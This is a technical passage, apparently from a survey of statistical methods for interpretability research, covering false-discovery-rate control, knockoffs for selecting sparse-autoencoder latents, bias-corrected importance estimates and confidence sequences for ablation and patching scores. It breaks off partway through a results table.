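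This guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. For about twenty years, statisticians believed it also held for two-sided tests of correlated normal variables. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample and proof found by GPT-5.6 Pro. At a target of 1 per cent, the counterexample's true rate is above 1.04 per cent. The excess is small, but a guarantee for every kind of dependence requires dividing the target by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is about 9.8 for 10,000 latents.

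Some interpretability papers already use the procedure. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies it to 18 ablation and patching tests, covering six language models and three methods, and 14 remain significant. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to 30 headline results, all of which pass, but leaves out two comparisons that had already failed. The omission is harmless here because the 30 p-values are all below 0.001, but a researcher who enters only the successes gets almost no correction. The procedure also can't correct for an earlier search through heads or layers unless the tests from that search are included.

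### Conditional independence as the null hypothesis

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs valid p-values, which are hard to obtain when we test whether a variable matters given hundreds of others. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) simulated logistic regressions with 500 cases and 200 covariates. The usual p-value of an irrelevant covariate fell below 0.05 in 17 to 19 per cent of the simulations. In one setting it fell below 0.001 more than 20 times as often as it should have.

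Candès and colleagues call a variable null if it is independent of the outcome given all the other variables. Conditional permutation is based on the same hypothesis. This hypothesis is about the population, not how much any particular model relies on the variable.

The definition fails when some variables determine others exactly. In an example from Candès and colleagues, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, $X_3 = X_1 - X_2$, and the outcome depends on $X_1 + X_2$. Any two of the three variables determine the third, so each is null, although together they carry all the available information about the outcome. Adding a little noise to $X_3$ makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ relevant again. Such exact dependence is rare among covariates but normal among components that all compute from the same input.

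Conditional independence also cannot be tested without further assumptions when the variables held fixed are continuous. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) consider tests of whether $X$ and $Y$ are independent given a continuous $Z$. They show that if a test's false-positive rate is at most 5 per cent for every continuous distribution with this independence, then its chance of detecting any given dependence is also at most 5 per cent, however large the sample. The test is therefore no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5 per cent of the time.

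To see roughly why, suppose the digits of $Z$ from the twentieth decimal place onward encode the value of $X$. $Z$ then determines $X$, so $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$. But the data look the same as data in which those digits are random and $X$ and $Y$ are dependent given $Z$. A test could look for the code only if the researcher knew which code to look for. If $Z$ has just two possible values, the researcher can avoid this difficulty by testing whether $X$ and $Y$ are independent within each group.

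Shah and Peters propose to regress both $X$ and $Y$ on $Z$ and test whether the residuals are correlated. The test is valid if both regressions are accurate enough, which is an assumption about the outcome as well as the covariates. In their model-X approach, Candès and colleagues instead assume that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the covariates, and they assume nothing about how the outcome depends on them. Assuming a known distribution is plausible when an experimenter controls the covariates or has a large amount of data without outcomes. Interpretability researchers can get such data, since they can record activations on as much unlabelled text as they like.

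A researcher who knows a covariate's distribution given the others can redraw the covariate from that distribution, recompute any importance score, and repeat. The share of redraws that score at least as high as the original gives a valid p-value. But each covariate needs its own set of redraws, small p-values require thousands of redraws, and each redraw often requires a new model fit. Knockoffs require only one fit for all the covariates.

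### Why an irrelevant variable's sign is a coin flip

A knockoff $\tilde X_j$ is an artificial copy of a variable $X_j$. The full set of copies must satisfy two conditions:

- *Swap property.* Exchanging any set of variables with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. With three variables, for instance, a researcher could exchange the second and third with their knockoffs, and the six columns would still be distributed as before.
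- *No link of their own to the outcome.* Given the original variables, the knockoffs are independent of $Y$. This holds automatically if the researcher generates them without looking at $Y$.

Conditional permutation only requires a redrawn covariate to keep the same joint distribution with the other original covariates. The swap property also requires the knockoffs to have the same joint distribution with one another as the original covariates do.

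The researcher then fits one model to the originals and knockoffs together. With the lasso, the importance of each column can be the absolute size of its coefficient. The statistic for variable $j$ is the difference

$$W_j = |\hat b_j| - |\tilde b_j|,$$

where $\hat b_j$ belongs to the original and $\tilde b_j$ to the knockoff. Exchanging the two columns changes the sign of $W_j$ and leaves every other $W$ as it was.

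Suppose that a patient's iron level is irrelevant to a disease once the other blood measurements are known. The swap property ensures that exchanging the iron column with its knockoff leaves the distribution of the columns unchanged. The exchange also leaves their relation to the disease unchanged, because neither column helps predict the disease once the other measurements are known. The observed data are therefore as likely as the same data with the two columns exchanged, so $W_j$ is as likely to be positive as negative. Candès and colleagues prove that, given the sizes of all the statistics, the signs of the irrelevant ones are independent fair coin flips.

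If iron does matter, the disease depends on the real iron level and not on the knockoff, so swapping the two columns changes their relation to the disease. $W_j$ then tends to be positive.

### Choosing the threshold

Because irrelevant variables fall equally often on either side of zero, the number of large negative statistics estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The version of the method called knockoff+ selects every variable whose statistic reaches a threshold. Write $N_-(t)$ for the number of statistics at or below $-t$, and $N_+(t)$ for the number at or above $t$. The threshold is the smallest positive $t$ for which

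$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q,$$

where $q$ is the target FDR. The candidates for $t$ are the sizes of the observed statistics.

Suppose that $q = 0.2$ and the twelve statistics are 5.0, 4.2, 3.9, 3.1, 2.8, 2.2, −1.5, 1.3, 0.9, −0.7, 0.4 and −0.2.

| $t$ | Statistics at or below $-t$ | Statistics at or above $t$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 9 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 9 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
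| 0.7 | 2 | 8 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 8 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 7 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 6 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 6 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The first ratio at or below 0.2 occurs at 2.2, so the threshold is 2.2 and the method selects six variables.

Without the added 1 in the numerator, the ratio at $t = 0.9$ would be 1/8, and the method would select eight variables. This version controls only a modified false discovery rate, which divides the number of false selections by the number of selected variables plus $1/q$. With $q = 0.2$, the denominator for eight selected variables would be 13 instead of 8.

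The added 1 also sets a minimum length for any non-empty list. The numerator is never below 1, so the list must have at least $1/q$ items, which is five at a target of 0.2 and ten at 0.1. If a behaviour depends on just three attention heads, knockoff+ with a target of 0.1 can select them only if at least seven other heads also have large positive statistics.

### Near-duplicate latents and the loss of power

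A knockoff is useful only if it differs enough from the original. For jointly normal variables with variance 1 and correlation matrix $\Sigma$, Candès and colleagues give the knockoffs the same correlations as the originals, except that a variable and its own knockoff have correlation $1 - s_j$. A larger $s_j$ gives a more distinct knockoff, but such a joint distribution exists only if $2\Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s)$ has no negative eigenvalue. The simplest choice is to use one value for all the variables, $s = \min(2\lambda_{\min}, 1)$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$.

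For two latents with correlation $\rho$, the smallest eigenvalue is $1 - \rho$, which gives these values:

| Correlation between the latents | Largest shared $s$ | Correlation of each latent with its own knockoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Suppose the correlation is 0.99 and the outcome depends only on the first latent. Its knockoff then explains 96 per cent ($0.98^2$) as much of the outcome's variance as the latent does. With noisy data, a fitted model may give the weight to either one, so $W$ is almost as likely to be negative as positive, even though the latent is relevant.

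When all variables share the same $s$, a single near-duplicate pair among 512 latents also makes all 512 knockoffs almost identical to their originals, because it lowers the smallest eigenvalue. Candès and colleagues warn that this construction has very low power with many variables, and they recommend choosing a separate $s_j$ for each one. This helps the other latents but not the pair, because the eigenvalue condition limits $s_j$ to twice the part of the variable's variance that the others leave unexplained, which is about 0.04 at a correlation of 0.99.

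A better way of constructing knockoffs could not remove this limit, because two nearly identical latents are both close to null, just as both have LOCO scores close to zero. The remedy is again to test them as one group.

### Semi-knockoffs

Ordinary knockoffs do not work directly with an already trained model, because it has no inputs for the knockoff columns. A researcher could replace each variable with its knockoff and measure the rise in loss, but this statistic lacks the sign-flip property. The model was also fitted to the original values, so it tends to do better on them even when the variable is irrelevant. The usual remedy is to hold out part of the data for testing, which lowers power.

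Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, avoid these problems by comparing two artificial versions of a variable instead of comparing the original with a copy:

1. Rebuild $X_j$ as in conditional permutation, from a prediction based on the other covariates and a shuffled residual.
2. Rebuild it a second time with a prediction that also uses the outcome.
3. Run the trained model on each version and subtract the second loss from the first.

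If $X_j$ is null, the outcome does not help to predict it. The two versions then have the same distribution, and the difference in loss is equally likely to be positive or negative. If $X_j$ matters, the second version keeps some of the association between $X_j$ and the outcome, and usually gives a smaller loss. Neither version uses the case's original value of $X_j$, so the same data can be used to train the model and run the test. A paired test over the cases gives a p-value for one variable, and the knockoff+ threshold gives a list of variables with a controlled FDR.

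The guarantees are exact if both predictions in steps 1 and 2 are the true conditional averages, but in practice the researcher has to estimate these. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the two loss distributions for a null variable approach each other as the sample grows, but they only conjecture that the signs stay fair. In one of their simulations, with 300 cases and 50 covariates, only one covariate was relevant, and a null covariate was nearly a copy of it. A version of the method that averages over five shuffles had the highest power of the methods they compared.

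This method could use the later layers of a frozen language model as the trained model and the latents as covariates, although Reyero Lobo and colleagues do not try it. Those layers would only be used to compute an importance score. The hypothesis would still concern the relation between a latent and the outcome, so rejecting it would not show that the later layers use the latent.

### Knockoffs inside neural networks

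The first uses of knockoffs inside networks were for pruning. *SCOP* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used them to remove redundant filters from image classifiers. It generated knockoff images and ran them through the network alongside the real ones, which gave each filter a real output and a knockoff output. It then combined the two outputs using learned weights and pruned the filters whose real output received little weight compared with the knockoff. In ResNet-101, this removed 57.8 per cent of the parameters and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.01 percentage points after fine-tuning. However, *SCOP* pruned a preset share of filters instead of using an FDR threshold. The swap property also holds only approximately in later layers, because each layer mixes the outputs of the one before.

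*NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) uses knockoffs to decide which neurons matter. Its tests use the network's own output for a class as the outcome, not the true label, so the results concern the network's behaviour.

For each layer, they look for the smallest set of neurons that contains all of the layer's information about that output. They then cluster the inputs by the selected neurons' activations to find out whether the network reaches the same answer in different ways.

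In one test, Vu and colleagues trained a small network to recognise digits and then retrained it to classify them only as odd or even. For the even class, the clusters matched the original digits best when there were five, one for each even digit. In CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, 60.6 per cent of the positive predictions were correct, but in one cluster of 150 only 36.7 per cent were. These results show that the selected neurons are informative, but they do not measure how many selections were false. The promised precision depends on accurate knockoffs for neurons that nearly determine one another.

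A list with a low FDR can also be long. Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, trained networks to describe images by learned concepts and used knockoffs to select the concepts related to the class label. With standard training methods, they selected more than 80 per cent of the concepts, because nearly every learned concept had some relation to the label. The null hypothesis is that the relation is exactly zero, and with enough data the test can reject it for relations too weak to matter. They got shorter lists only by adding a training penalty that pushes most concepts' coefficients towards zero.

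The most recent of these papers, *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, June 2026), combines variable selection with pruning. They make knockoffs of the input variables and train a network on the original inputs and the knockoffs together. They score each weight by the largest penalty under which it stays nonzero, and each input by the weights attached to it. They then delete the lowest-scoring weights and any neuron left without connections. The user chooses what share of weights to delete, so the FDR target applies to the inputs and not to the weights or neurons.

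Control of the FDR was imperfect even for the inputs. Their threshold omits the added 1, and in one setting one of their filters had an average FDR of 0.22 when the target was 0.1. Liao and colleagues also report rates above the target for strongly skewed inputs, and suggest that knockoffs matching only means and covariances may be inadequate for such data.

### The selection of 129 latents in Pythia-70M

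Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to autoencoder latents. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, through the small language model Pythia-70M. An autoencoder for layer 3 gave 32,768 latents, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. A lasso-type logistic regression predicted the label from these latents and their knockoffs. At a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents.

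Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution with the latents' estimated means and covariances. Latents are not normally distributed, because most are exactly zero on many inputs. The latent with the third-highest statistic was active on only 5.2 per cent of the sentences, so its column is almost all zeros, while its knockoff is continuous and almost never exactly zero. The two columns are easy to tell apart, so the swap property fails and nothing guarantees that the signs of irrelevant latents are fair coin flips. Enkhbayar acknowledges the normal approximation in the abstract, but elsewhere says the guarantee does not assume normality.

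The study also used a single $s$ for all 512 latents, computed from their covariance matrix without first scaling them to equal variance. The smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is never larger than the smallest variance, so one latent that barely varies makes $s$ small for all of them. Enkhbayar does not report $s$ or the correlations between latents and their knockoffs, which readers need to judge the power of the test.

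Preselecting latents by activity does not invalidate the test, because the selection does not use the labels. But it changes the hypothesis, which is now about what information a latent adds to the other 511, not to the whole dictionary. A selected latent may seem informative only because it correlates with a more informative one among the 32,256 left out, and latents that rarely activate were unlikely to be selected.

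All the results come from one random seed. Another random draw of the knockoffs would give somewhat different statistics and probably a different list of discoveries. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that at most 10 per cent of the 129 discoveries are false. This would be wrong even with perfect knockoffs, because the guarantee limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, not the share in any one list.

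The paper's conclusion that the other 75 per cent of the latents are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow either. A relevant latent can miss the threshold because the test lacks power or because another latent duplicates it. The study's own figures suggest that some relevant latents were missed. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. If the knockoffs were valid, irrelevant latents would be about equally likely to have positive or negative statistics, so at most about 180 of the positive statistics would belong to irrelevant latents. At least 152 latents would then be relevant, give or take about 20. If about 13 of the 129 selected latents were false discoveries, the threshold missed roughly 36 relevant latents.

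A knockoff contains no information about the label beyond what is in the original latents. Enkhbayar nevertheless interprets strongly negative statistics as a sign of misleading latents, whose knockoffs carry more useful signal than they do. Half of the irrelevant latents are expected to have negative statistics, and the method uses these to estimate the number of false positives. With 129 selections at a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the threshold rule allows up to 11 statistics at or below −0.158. The five that Enkhbayar highlights, from −0.297 to −0.445, count toward that limit.

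The paper also reports that the average statistic of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute value of the others, and treats a ratio between 2 and 3 as meaningful. But selecting the largest values guarantees a high ratio, and if all 512 statistics were pure noise from a normal distribution, the ratio for the top quarter would still be about 2.

A more basic limitation is that the outcome was the reviewers' sentiment, not the model's output. The test identifies latents that carry information about sentiment, and it would select the same latents even if the later layers ignored all of them. Enkhbayar accepts that the selected latents may not be causally important and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

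### What a sound application would need

To study what a network does, the outcome should be the network's own output, as in *NeuCEPT*. As with conditional permutation, the researcher can hold the prompt's template fixed instead of the other components. The template takes a limited number of values, so the impossibility result of Shah and Peters does not apply, and the researcher can generate as many prompts from each template as needed. Shuffling a component's values among prompts with the same template would give a valid test of whether the component is related to the output within templates, but it would not separate the component from others that carry the same information.

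If the researcher wants to separate latents, the knockoffs have to reproduce their sparsity. A generator could first sample whether each latent is active and then sample a value for each active one, and it could learn both steps from unlabelled text. To check the swap property, the researcher could train a classifier to distinguish intact rows from rows in which some columns have been exchanged with their knockoffs. Accuracy above chance would show that the knockoffs are faulty.

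Researchers can also check the method with simulated outcomes. They would take real activations, make an artificial outcome depend on a few chosen latents, and count the false selections and the chosen latents that the method misses. This would reveal any loss of power from near-duplicate latents, which the researchers could then combine into groups before testing. The grouping should not use the outcomes in the test data.

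The researcher should also repeat the analysis with new knockoffs and report how often each latent is selected. Liao and colleagues similarly keep the variables selected in at least half of ten training runs, although they vary the training and not the knockoffs. Their evidence that this voting method has low error rates is empirical, and they do not prove that it controls the FDR.

Finally, the selected latents need an ablation test on new prompts, because knockoffs show only that a latent is related to the network's output. If the researcher tests many latents this way, the ablation results need their own correction for multiple testing.

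## Standard errors and confidence intervals for importance

A list of selected latents leaves out how large each latent's effect is and how precisely the data determine it. The standard error measures that precision. It is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. It covers the true value in about 95 per cent of samples if the estimate is roughly normally distributed and any bias is small compared with the standard error. Importance scores computed from machine-learning fits can violate both conditions.

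### Why the obvious estimate is biased

Under squared error, the population LOCO score of covariate $j$ is

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the best predictor with all the covariates and $\mu_{-j}$ is the best predictor without covariate $j$. An obvious way to estimate it is to fit both functions by machine learning, put the fits $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\mu_{-j}$ into the formula and average over the sample. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2017), in *Nonparametric variable importance assessment using machine learning techniques*, call this the naive estimator. Its weakness is that learning algorithms are tuned to predict well. They accept some bias, for instance by shrinking coefficients, in return for less variance, and the best trade-off for prediction is not the best one for estimating $\psi$.

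Suppose $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_1$ has variance 1 and is the only covariate. Without $X_1$, the best prediction is 0, so $\psi = 1$. If the algorithm shrinks the coefficient and returns $0.9X_1$, the naive estimate is about 0.81, however many cases we average over.

A larger training sample would improve the fit, but the bias often shrinks more slowly than the standard error, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. If the error in the fit, and with it the bias, shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, then, ignoring constants, the bias is about 3 standard errors with 1,000 cases and 10 with a million. The interval therefore becomes less likely to contain the true importance as the sample grows. Williamson and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with 100 to 10,000 cases. They used the bootstrap, which redraws cases from the sample, to compute intervals around the naive estimate, and the coverage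 of these intervals fell quickly as the sample grew.

### Influence functions and the one-step correction

An influence function describes how much each observation moves an estimate. Kennedy (2015), in *Semiparametric Theory and Empirical Processes in Causal Inference*, defines it through the approximation

$$\hat\psi - \psi \approx \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n D(Z_i),$$

where $Z_i$ is the $i$-th observation, $D$ has mean zero and finite variance, and the remaining error is small compared with $1/\sqrt n$. For a sample average, $D(Z)$ is simply $Z$ minus the true mean. Because the right-hand side is an average of independent terms, the central limit theorem makes the estimate approximately normal. Its standard error is the standard deviation of $D$ divided by $\sqrt n$.

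For the squared-error score, the influence function is

$$D = 2\,(Y - \mu)(\mu - \mu_{-j}) + (\mu - \mu_{-j})^2 - \psi.$$

The naive estimator leaves out the first term. That term averages zero at the true $\mu$, but not at a biased fit. The one-step correction computes $D$ for every case from the fits and adds its average to the naive estimate. In the shrinkage example, the correction is $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, which raises the estimate from 0.81 to 0.99. The remaining error, 0.01, is the square of the coefficient's error.

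A little algebra turns the influence function into a more familiar form:

$$D = (Y - \mu_{-j})^2 - (Y - \mu)^2 - \psi.$$

The influence function for a case is the rise in its squared error minus the average rise. The corrected estimate is therefore the difference between the two fits' mean squared errors, which is what LOCO computes with squared error. A researcher who subtracts mean squared errors has already made the correction, and can calculate the standard error from the spread of the rises across cases.

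This is why the estimator in Williamson and colleagues' 2021 framework needs no further correction. At the minimum of the expected loss the slope is zero, so a small error in the predictor changes the loss only in proportion to the error's square. For squared error, Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, give the exact size of what remains. With the fits held fixed, the expected difference in loss misses $\psi$ by

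$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\mu_{-j} - \mu_{-j})^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\mu - \mu)^2\big].$$

Both terms are squares, and they partly cancel. They are negligible compared with the standard error if each fit's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. At the rate of $n^{-1/3}$ used above, each term is about 0.3 standard errors with 1,000 cases and 0.1 with a million.

This argument does not protect against overfitting, which makes the loss on the training cases too small. LOCO avoids this by holding out half the data, but then only half of the cases contribute to the score. Cross-fitting uses all of them:

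1. Divide the cases into several folds, for example five.
2. For each fold, fit both functions on the other folds.
3. For each case in the fold, compute the rise in loss with these two functions.
4. Average the rises over all cases, and compute the standard error from their standard deviation.

Each function is tested only on cases that were not used to fit it. Without this separation, the theory requires a limit on how complicated the fitted functions can be.

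### When the true importance is zero

These intervals fail for a covariate that adds nothing to the prediction. Then $\mu$ and $\mu_{-j}$ are the same function, so the influence function is zero for every case. Only the approximation's remainder is left, which consists of errors in the fits and need not be normal or centred on zero. The two fits also make similar predictions, so the case-by-case rises vary little and the computed standard error is small. The interval can therefore be narrow and still miss the true importance, which is zero.

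Williamson and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on the square of $X_1$ but not on $X_2$. Confidence intervals for the importance of $X_2$ almost never contained the true value of zero, even with the one-step correction.

Hudson (2023), in *Nonparametric inference on non-negative dissimilarity measures*, attributes the failure to the fact that importance cannot be negative. Zero importance is therefore a minimum, where the slope of importance with respect to the distribution of the data is zero. This zero slope removes the first-order error in the fits, but it also removes the term that normally determines the standard error. Statisticians can often work out how the remainder is distributed if the models have a fixed number of coefficients, but this is difficult with flexible models.

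The failure can also make a test too cautious. Suppose we estimate the square of an unknown mean by squaring the sample average. If the true mean is zero, the usual one-sided test at the 5 per cent level rejects in only about 0.1 per cent of samples.

Chamma and colleagues found false positives when they applied a t-test to marginal permutation scores. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) attributes these to the vanishing influence function. Another cause is that the fitted model puts some weight on irrelevant covariates, as in Chamma and colleagues' linear example.

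### Splitting the sample, and what it costs

The best possible loss with a covariate and the best possible loss without it each have a nonzero influence function. To keep the errors in estimating them from cancelling, Williamson and colleagues estimate the two losses on separate halves of the data. The errors are then independent, so the estimated difference keeps a normal distribution even when the true importance is zero.

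Losing the cancellation also makes the repaired estimate much less precise. Suppose the noise is normal with variance 1, dropping a covariate raises the expected squared error by 0.04, and there are 1,000 cases. When both functions predict the same cases, the standard error of the difference is about 0.013, so the estimate is typically three standard errors from zero. When each function predicts a separate 500 cases, the standard error is 0.091, and a one-sided test would detect the covariate only about 11 per cent of the time. Matching the precision of the paired comparison would take about 50 times as many cases.

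In the experiments in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025), splitting was ineffective because it increased both variability and bias. One alternative the paper describes is to widen the confidence interval by $c/\sqrt n$ for some constant $c$. When the true importance is zero, the estimate's error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, so the extra margin covers it for large enough $n$. However, the theory does not determine $c$.

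Splitting can even undo the bias correction. *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) studies whether a treatment's effect varies between people. Nobody observes that effect directly, so both losses depend on other estimated quantities. The errors in those estimates cancel only if both losses use the same estimates, so computing the losses on separate halves of the data brings back the first-order bias. Ordinary prediction does not have this problem because the outcome is observed.

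Two other approaches avoid splitting. Hudson rewrites the importance as the largest of many simple one-dimensional quantities and estimates each one, which gives a usable distribution when the true importance is zero. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) uses an independence assumption to build a randomisation test of zero importance that is valid in samples of any size.

### Intervals for one particular model

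The difficulties so far come from estimating the best possible predictors, and they matter less if the target is a covariate's importance to one fitted model. Zhao and Williamson compare intervals for the two targets. For the fitted model, they use a method that trains many models, each on a random subset of cases and covariates. For each case, the method averages the predictions of the models that did not train on that case, then averages again using only those that also lacked the covariate. It records how much the loss rises from the first average to the second, and the interval comes from the ordinary standard error of these rises.

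In 200 simulated data sets with 1,000 cases and 60 covariates, the population importance of one relevant covariate was 0.071. Its importance to a fitted linear regression, which was the wrong kind of model for these data, was only 0.057. The intervals for importance to the fitted model did fairly well for that target, covering 0.057 in 86.5 per cent of data sets, but they covered 0.071 in only 58.5 per cent. With random forests, the same kind of interval covered its own target at most 11 per cent of the time. Zhao and Williamson computed that target once for each algorithm rather than for each data set, so the figures only roughly measure how well the intervals work for a given ensemble.

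A trained network is also one particular model, but a simpler case than these ensembles. Its weights are fixed before the study begins, and ablating a component gives an exact change in loss for each prompt, so there is no best predictor to estimate and nothing to correct. If a researcher draws $n$ prompts independently, the score is the average of the $n$ changes in loss, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. For example, if ablating a head raises the loss by 0.20 on average over 400 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.045 and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.11 to 0.29.

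The problem at zero importance also disappears. If a component has no effect on any prompt, every difference is zero, and so is the estimate. If it helps on some prompts and hurts on others, the average can be zero but the differences still vary, so the usual interval works.

Rare effects are a bigger problem. Suppose that ablating a component raises the loss by 1 on one prompt in a hundred and has no effect on the rest. The true score is 0.01, but 37 per cent of random samples of 100 prompts contain no affected prompt. In those samples, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, so the confidence interval contains only zero and misses the true score.

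Resample ablation adds a second source of randomness, the prompt that supplies the replacement value. If each prompt gets one independently drawn replacement, the ordinary formula already includes this variation. If each prompt gets several, the researcher should first average the results within each prompt. With 100 prompts, ten replacements per prompt, and a variance of 1 both between prompts and between replacements, the standard error is $\sqrt{(1 + 0.1)/100} = 0.105$. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent would give 0.045, less than half the correct value.

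### Replacement values that have to be learned

Correction also matters when part of the ablation is learned from data. Conditional permutation, for instance, requires the distribution of a covariate given the others. In the linear example, if the learned distribution has the right mean but a variance 10 per cent too large, the score is 5 per cent too large. The error in the score is proportional to the error in the variance, and a larger test set does not remove it.

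In *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance*, Wang and colleagues derive the influence function for this case and compare two ways to use it. The one-step method adds a correction to the final score. Targeted learning instead adjusts the estimated distribution, recomputes the influence function, and repeats until the function's average is about zero, at which point the plain formula needs no correction. In simulations with 1,500 cases, targeted learning had less bias and better coverage than the one-step method with random forests and support vector machines. With a third kind of model, it did worse at high correlations. Each setting had only 80 data sets, so small differences in coverage could be due to chance. A researcher studying a network can avoid the need for a learned distribution by drawing replacements from prompts with the same template.

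Optimal ablation also learns its replacement value, but here Williamson and colleagues' argument about optima helps. This extension is an inference from their argument, not a result that Li and Janson prove. Let $h(a)$ be the expected loss when a researcher holds the component at $a$, let $a^*$ be the best constant, and let $\hat a$ be the constant found from a sample. The slope of $h$ at $a^*$ is zero, so for a smooth loss

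$$h(\hat a) - h(a^*) \approx \tfrac12\, h''(a^*)\,(\hat a - a^*)^2.$$

If $h(a) = 1 + (a - a^*)^2$, an error of 0.1 in the constant $a$ raises the loss from 1 to 1.01. So with enough data, the ordinary standard error of the losses on new prompts is sufficient, unless the search stops well short of the optimum.

Mean ablation lacks this protection because the mean usually does not minimize $h$. If the true mean lies 0.5 above $a^*$, the loss there is 1.25, and an error of 0.1 in the estimated mean changes it to 1.16 or 1.36. A mean estimated from a few prompts therefore adds a first-order error that the ordinary standard error does not include. The simplest remedy is to fix the mean in advance from a large data set and state its value as part of the estimand.

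The argument about optima assumes that the researcher measures the loss on new prompts. On the prompts used to find $\hat a$, the loss is too low because $\hat a$ was fitted to them. For a head in GPT-2 small, the constant is a vector of 64 numbers. Suppose, as a simple model, that the later computation multiplies this vector by normally distributed weights that vary from prompt to prompt, and that the loss is squared error. With 640 prompts, the average loss on the fitting prompts would be 10 per cent below the true minimum. On new prompts it would be 11 per cent above, since $\hat a$ is not quite the best constant. The error on new prompts is safer because $h(\hat a)$ cannot be smaller than $h(a^*)$, so the upper end of an interval from new prompts is still a valid upper limit for the optimal gap.

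The zero-importance problem can also arise here. If holding the component at $a^*$ leaves every output unchanged, the true gap is zero, but a slightly wrong constant makes the loss positive on nearly every prompt. An interval computed from those losses can exclude zero even though the component contributes nothing. A significantly positive optimal gap is therefore not enough to show that a component matters, and the researcher should also check whether the gap keeps shrinking as they use more prompts to find the constant.

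### Certified Interventional Fidelity

*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July 2026, is the most complete proposal for putting confidence intervals on ablation and patching scores. It treats a score as the average of a number between 0 and 1 over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. In a patching study, the number is the share of the clean logit difference that a patch restores in the corrupted run, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

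For a sample size chosen in advance, the paper uses Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the average of $n$ independent runs is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true mean. This holds for every sample size and every distribution between 0 and 1, so it also covers rare effects. A half-width of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence takes $\log(40)/(2 \times 0.05^2)$, or 738 runs. The usual normal interval would need at most 385, but it is only approximate.

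A fixed-sample interval loses its stated coverage if a researcher looks at the results repeatedly and stops when they are favourable. An ordinary 95 per cent interval checked at five equally spaced points will exclude the true value at least once in about 14 per cent of studies. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with probability $1 - \delta$, so the researcher can stop at any time for any reason. The simplest construction divides the error probability $\delta$ among the sample sizes, giving $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ to size $n$. The resulting intervals are wider, with a half-width of 0.109 instead of 0.05 after 738 runs, and reaching 0.05 takes about 4,200 runs.

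A second construction, based on betting, needs far fewer runs when the scores vary little. For each candidate value $m$ of the true mean, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The researcher therefore rules out any $m$ for which the capital reaches 20. Suppose that the scores are all close to 0.97 and the candidate is 0.90. With the largest bet the method allows, the capital grows by about 3.5 per cent per run and reaches 20 after 87 runs.

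The framework also permits adaptive sampling, in which a researcher who finds failures tests more interventions like them. Suppose 10 per cent of interventions are hard and score 0, while the rest score 1, so the true mean is 0.9. If the hard ones make up 37 per cent of the researcher's tests, the plain average falls to 0.63. Weighting each test by its probability under the original distribution divided by its actual probability gives the easy tests a weight of 1.43 and restores the average to 0.9. To keep the weights from becoming too large, the researcher always draws a fixed share of the tests from the original distribution.

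### Results on MNIST and indirect object identification

The first experiment took a small network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits, reduced one layer from 512 neurons to 256 or fewer, and tested whether the smaller network still matched the original under interventions. Each test replaced the values of some retained neurons in both networks with their values from another image, then compared the networks' predictions. The second experiment restored groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task.

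The table lists how many runs are needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a score exceeds a threshold. Each neuron in the MNIST tests had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped.

| Object tested | Estimated score | Threshold | Runs, Hoeffding sequence | Runs, betting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
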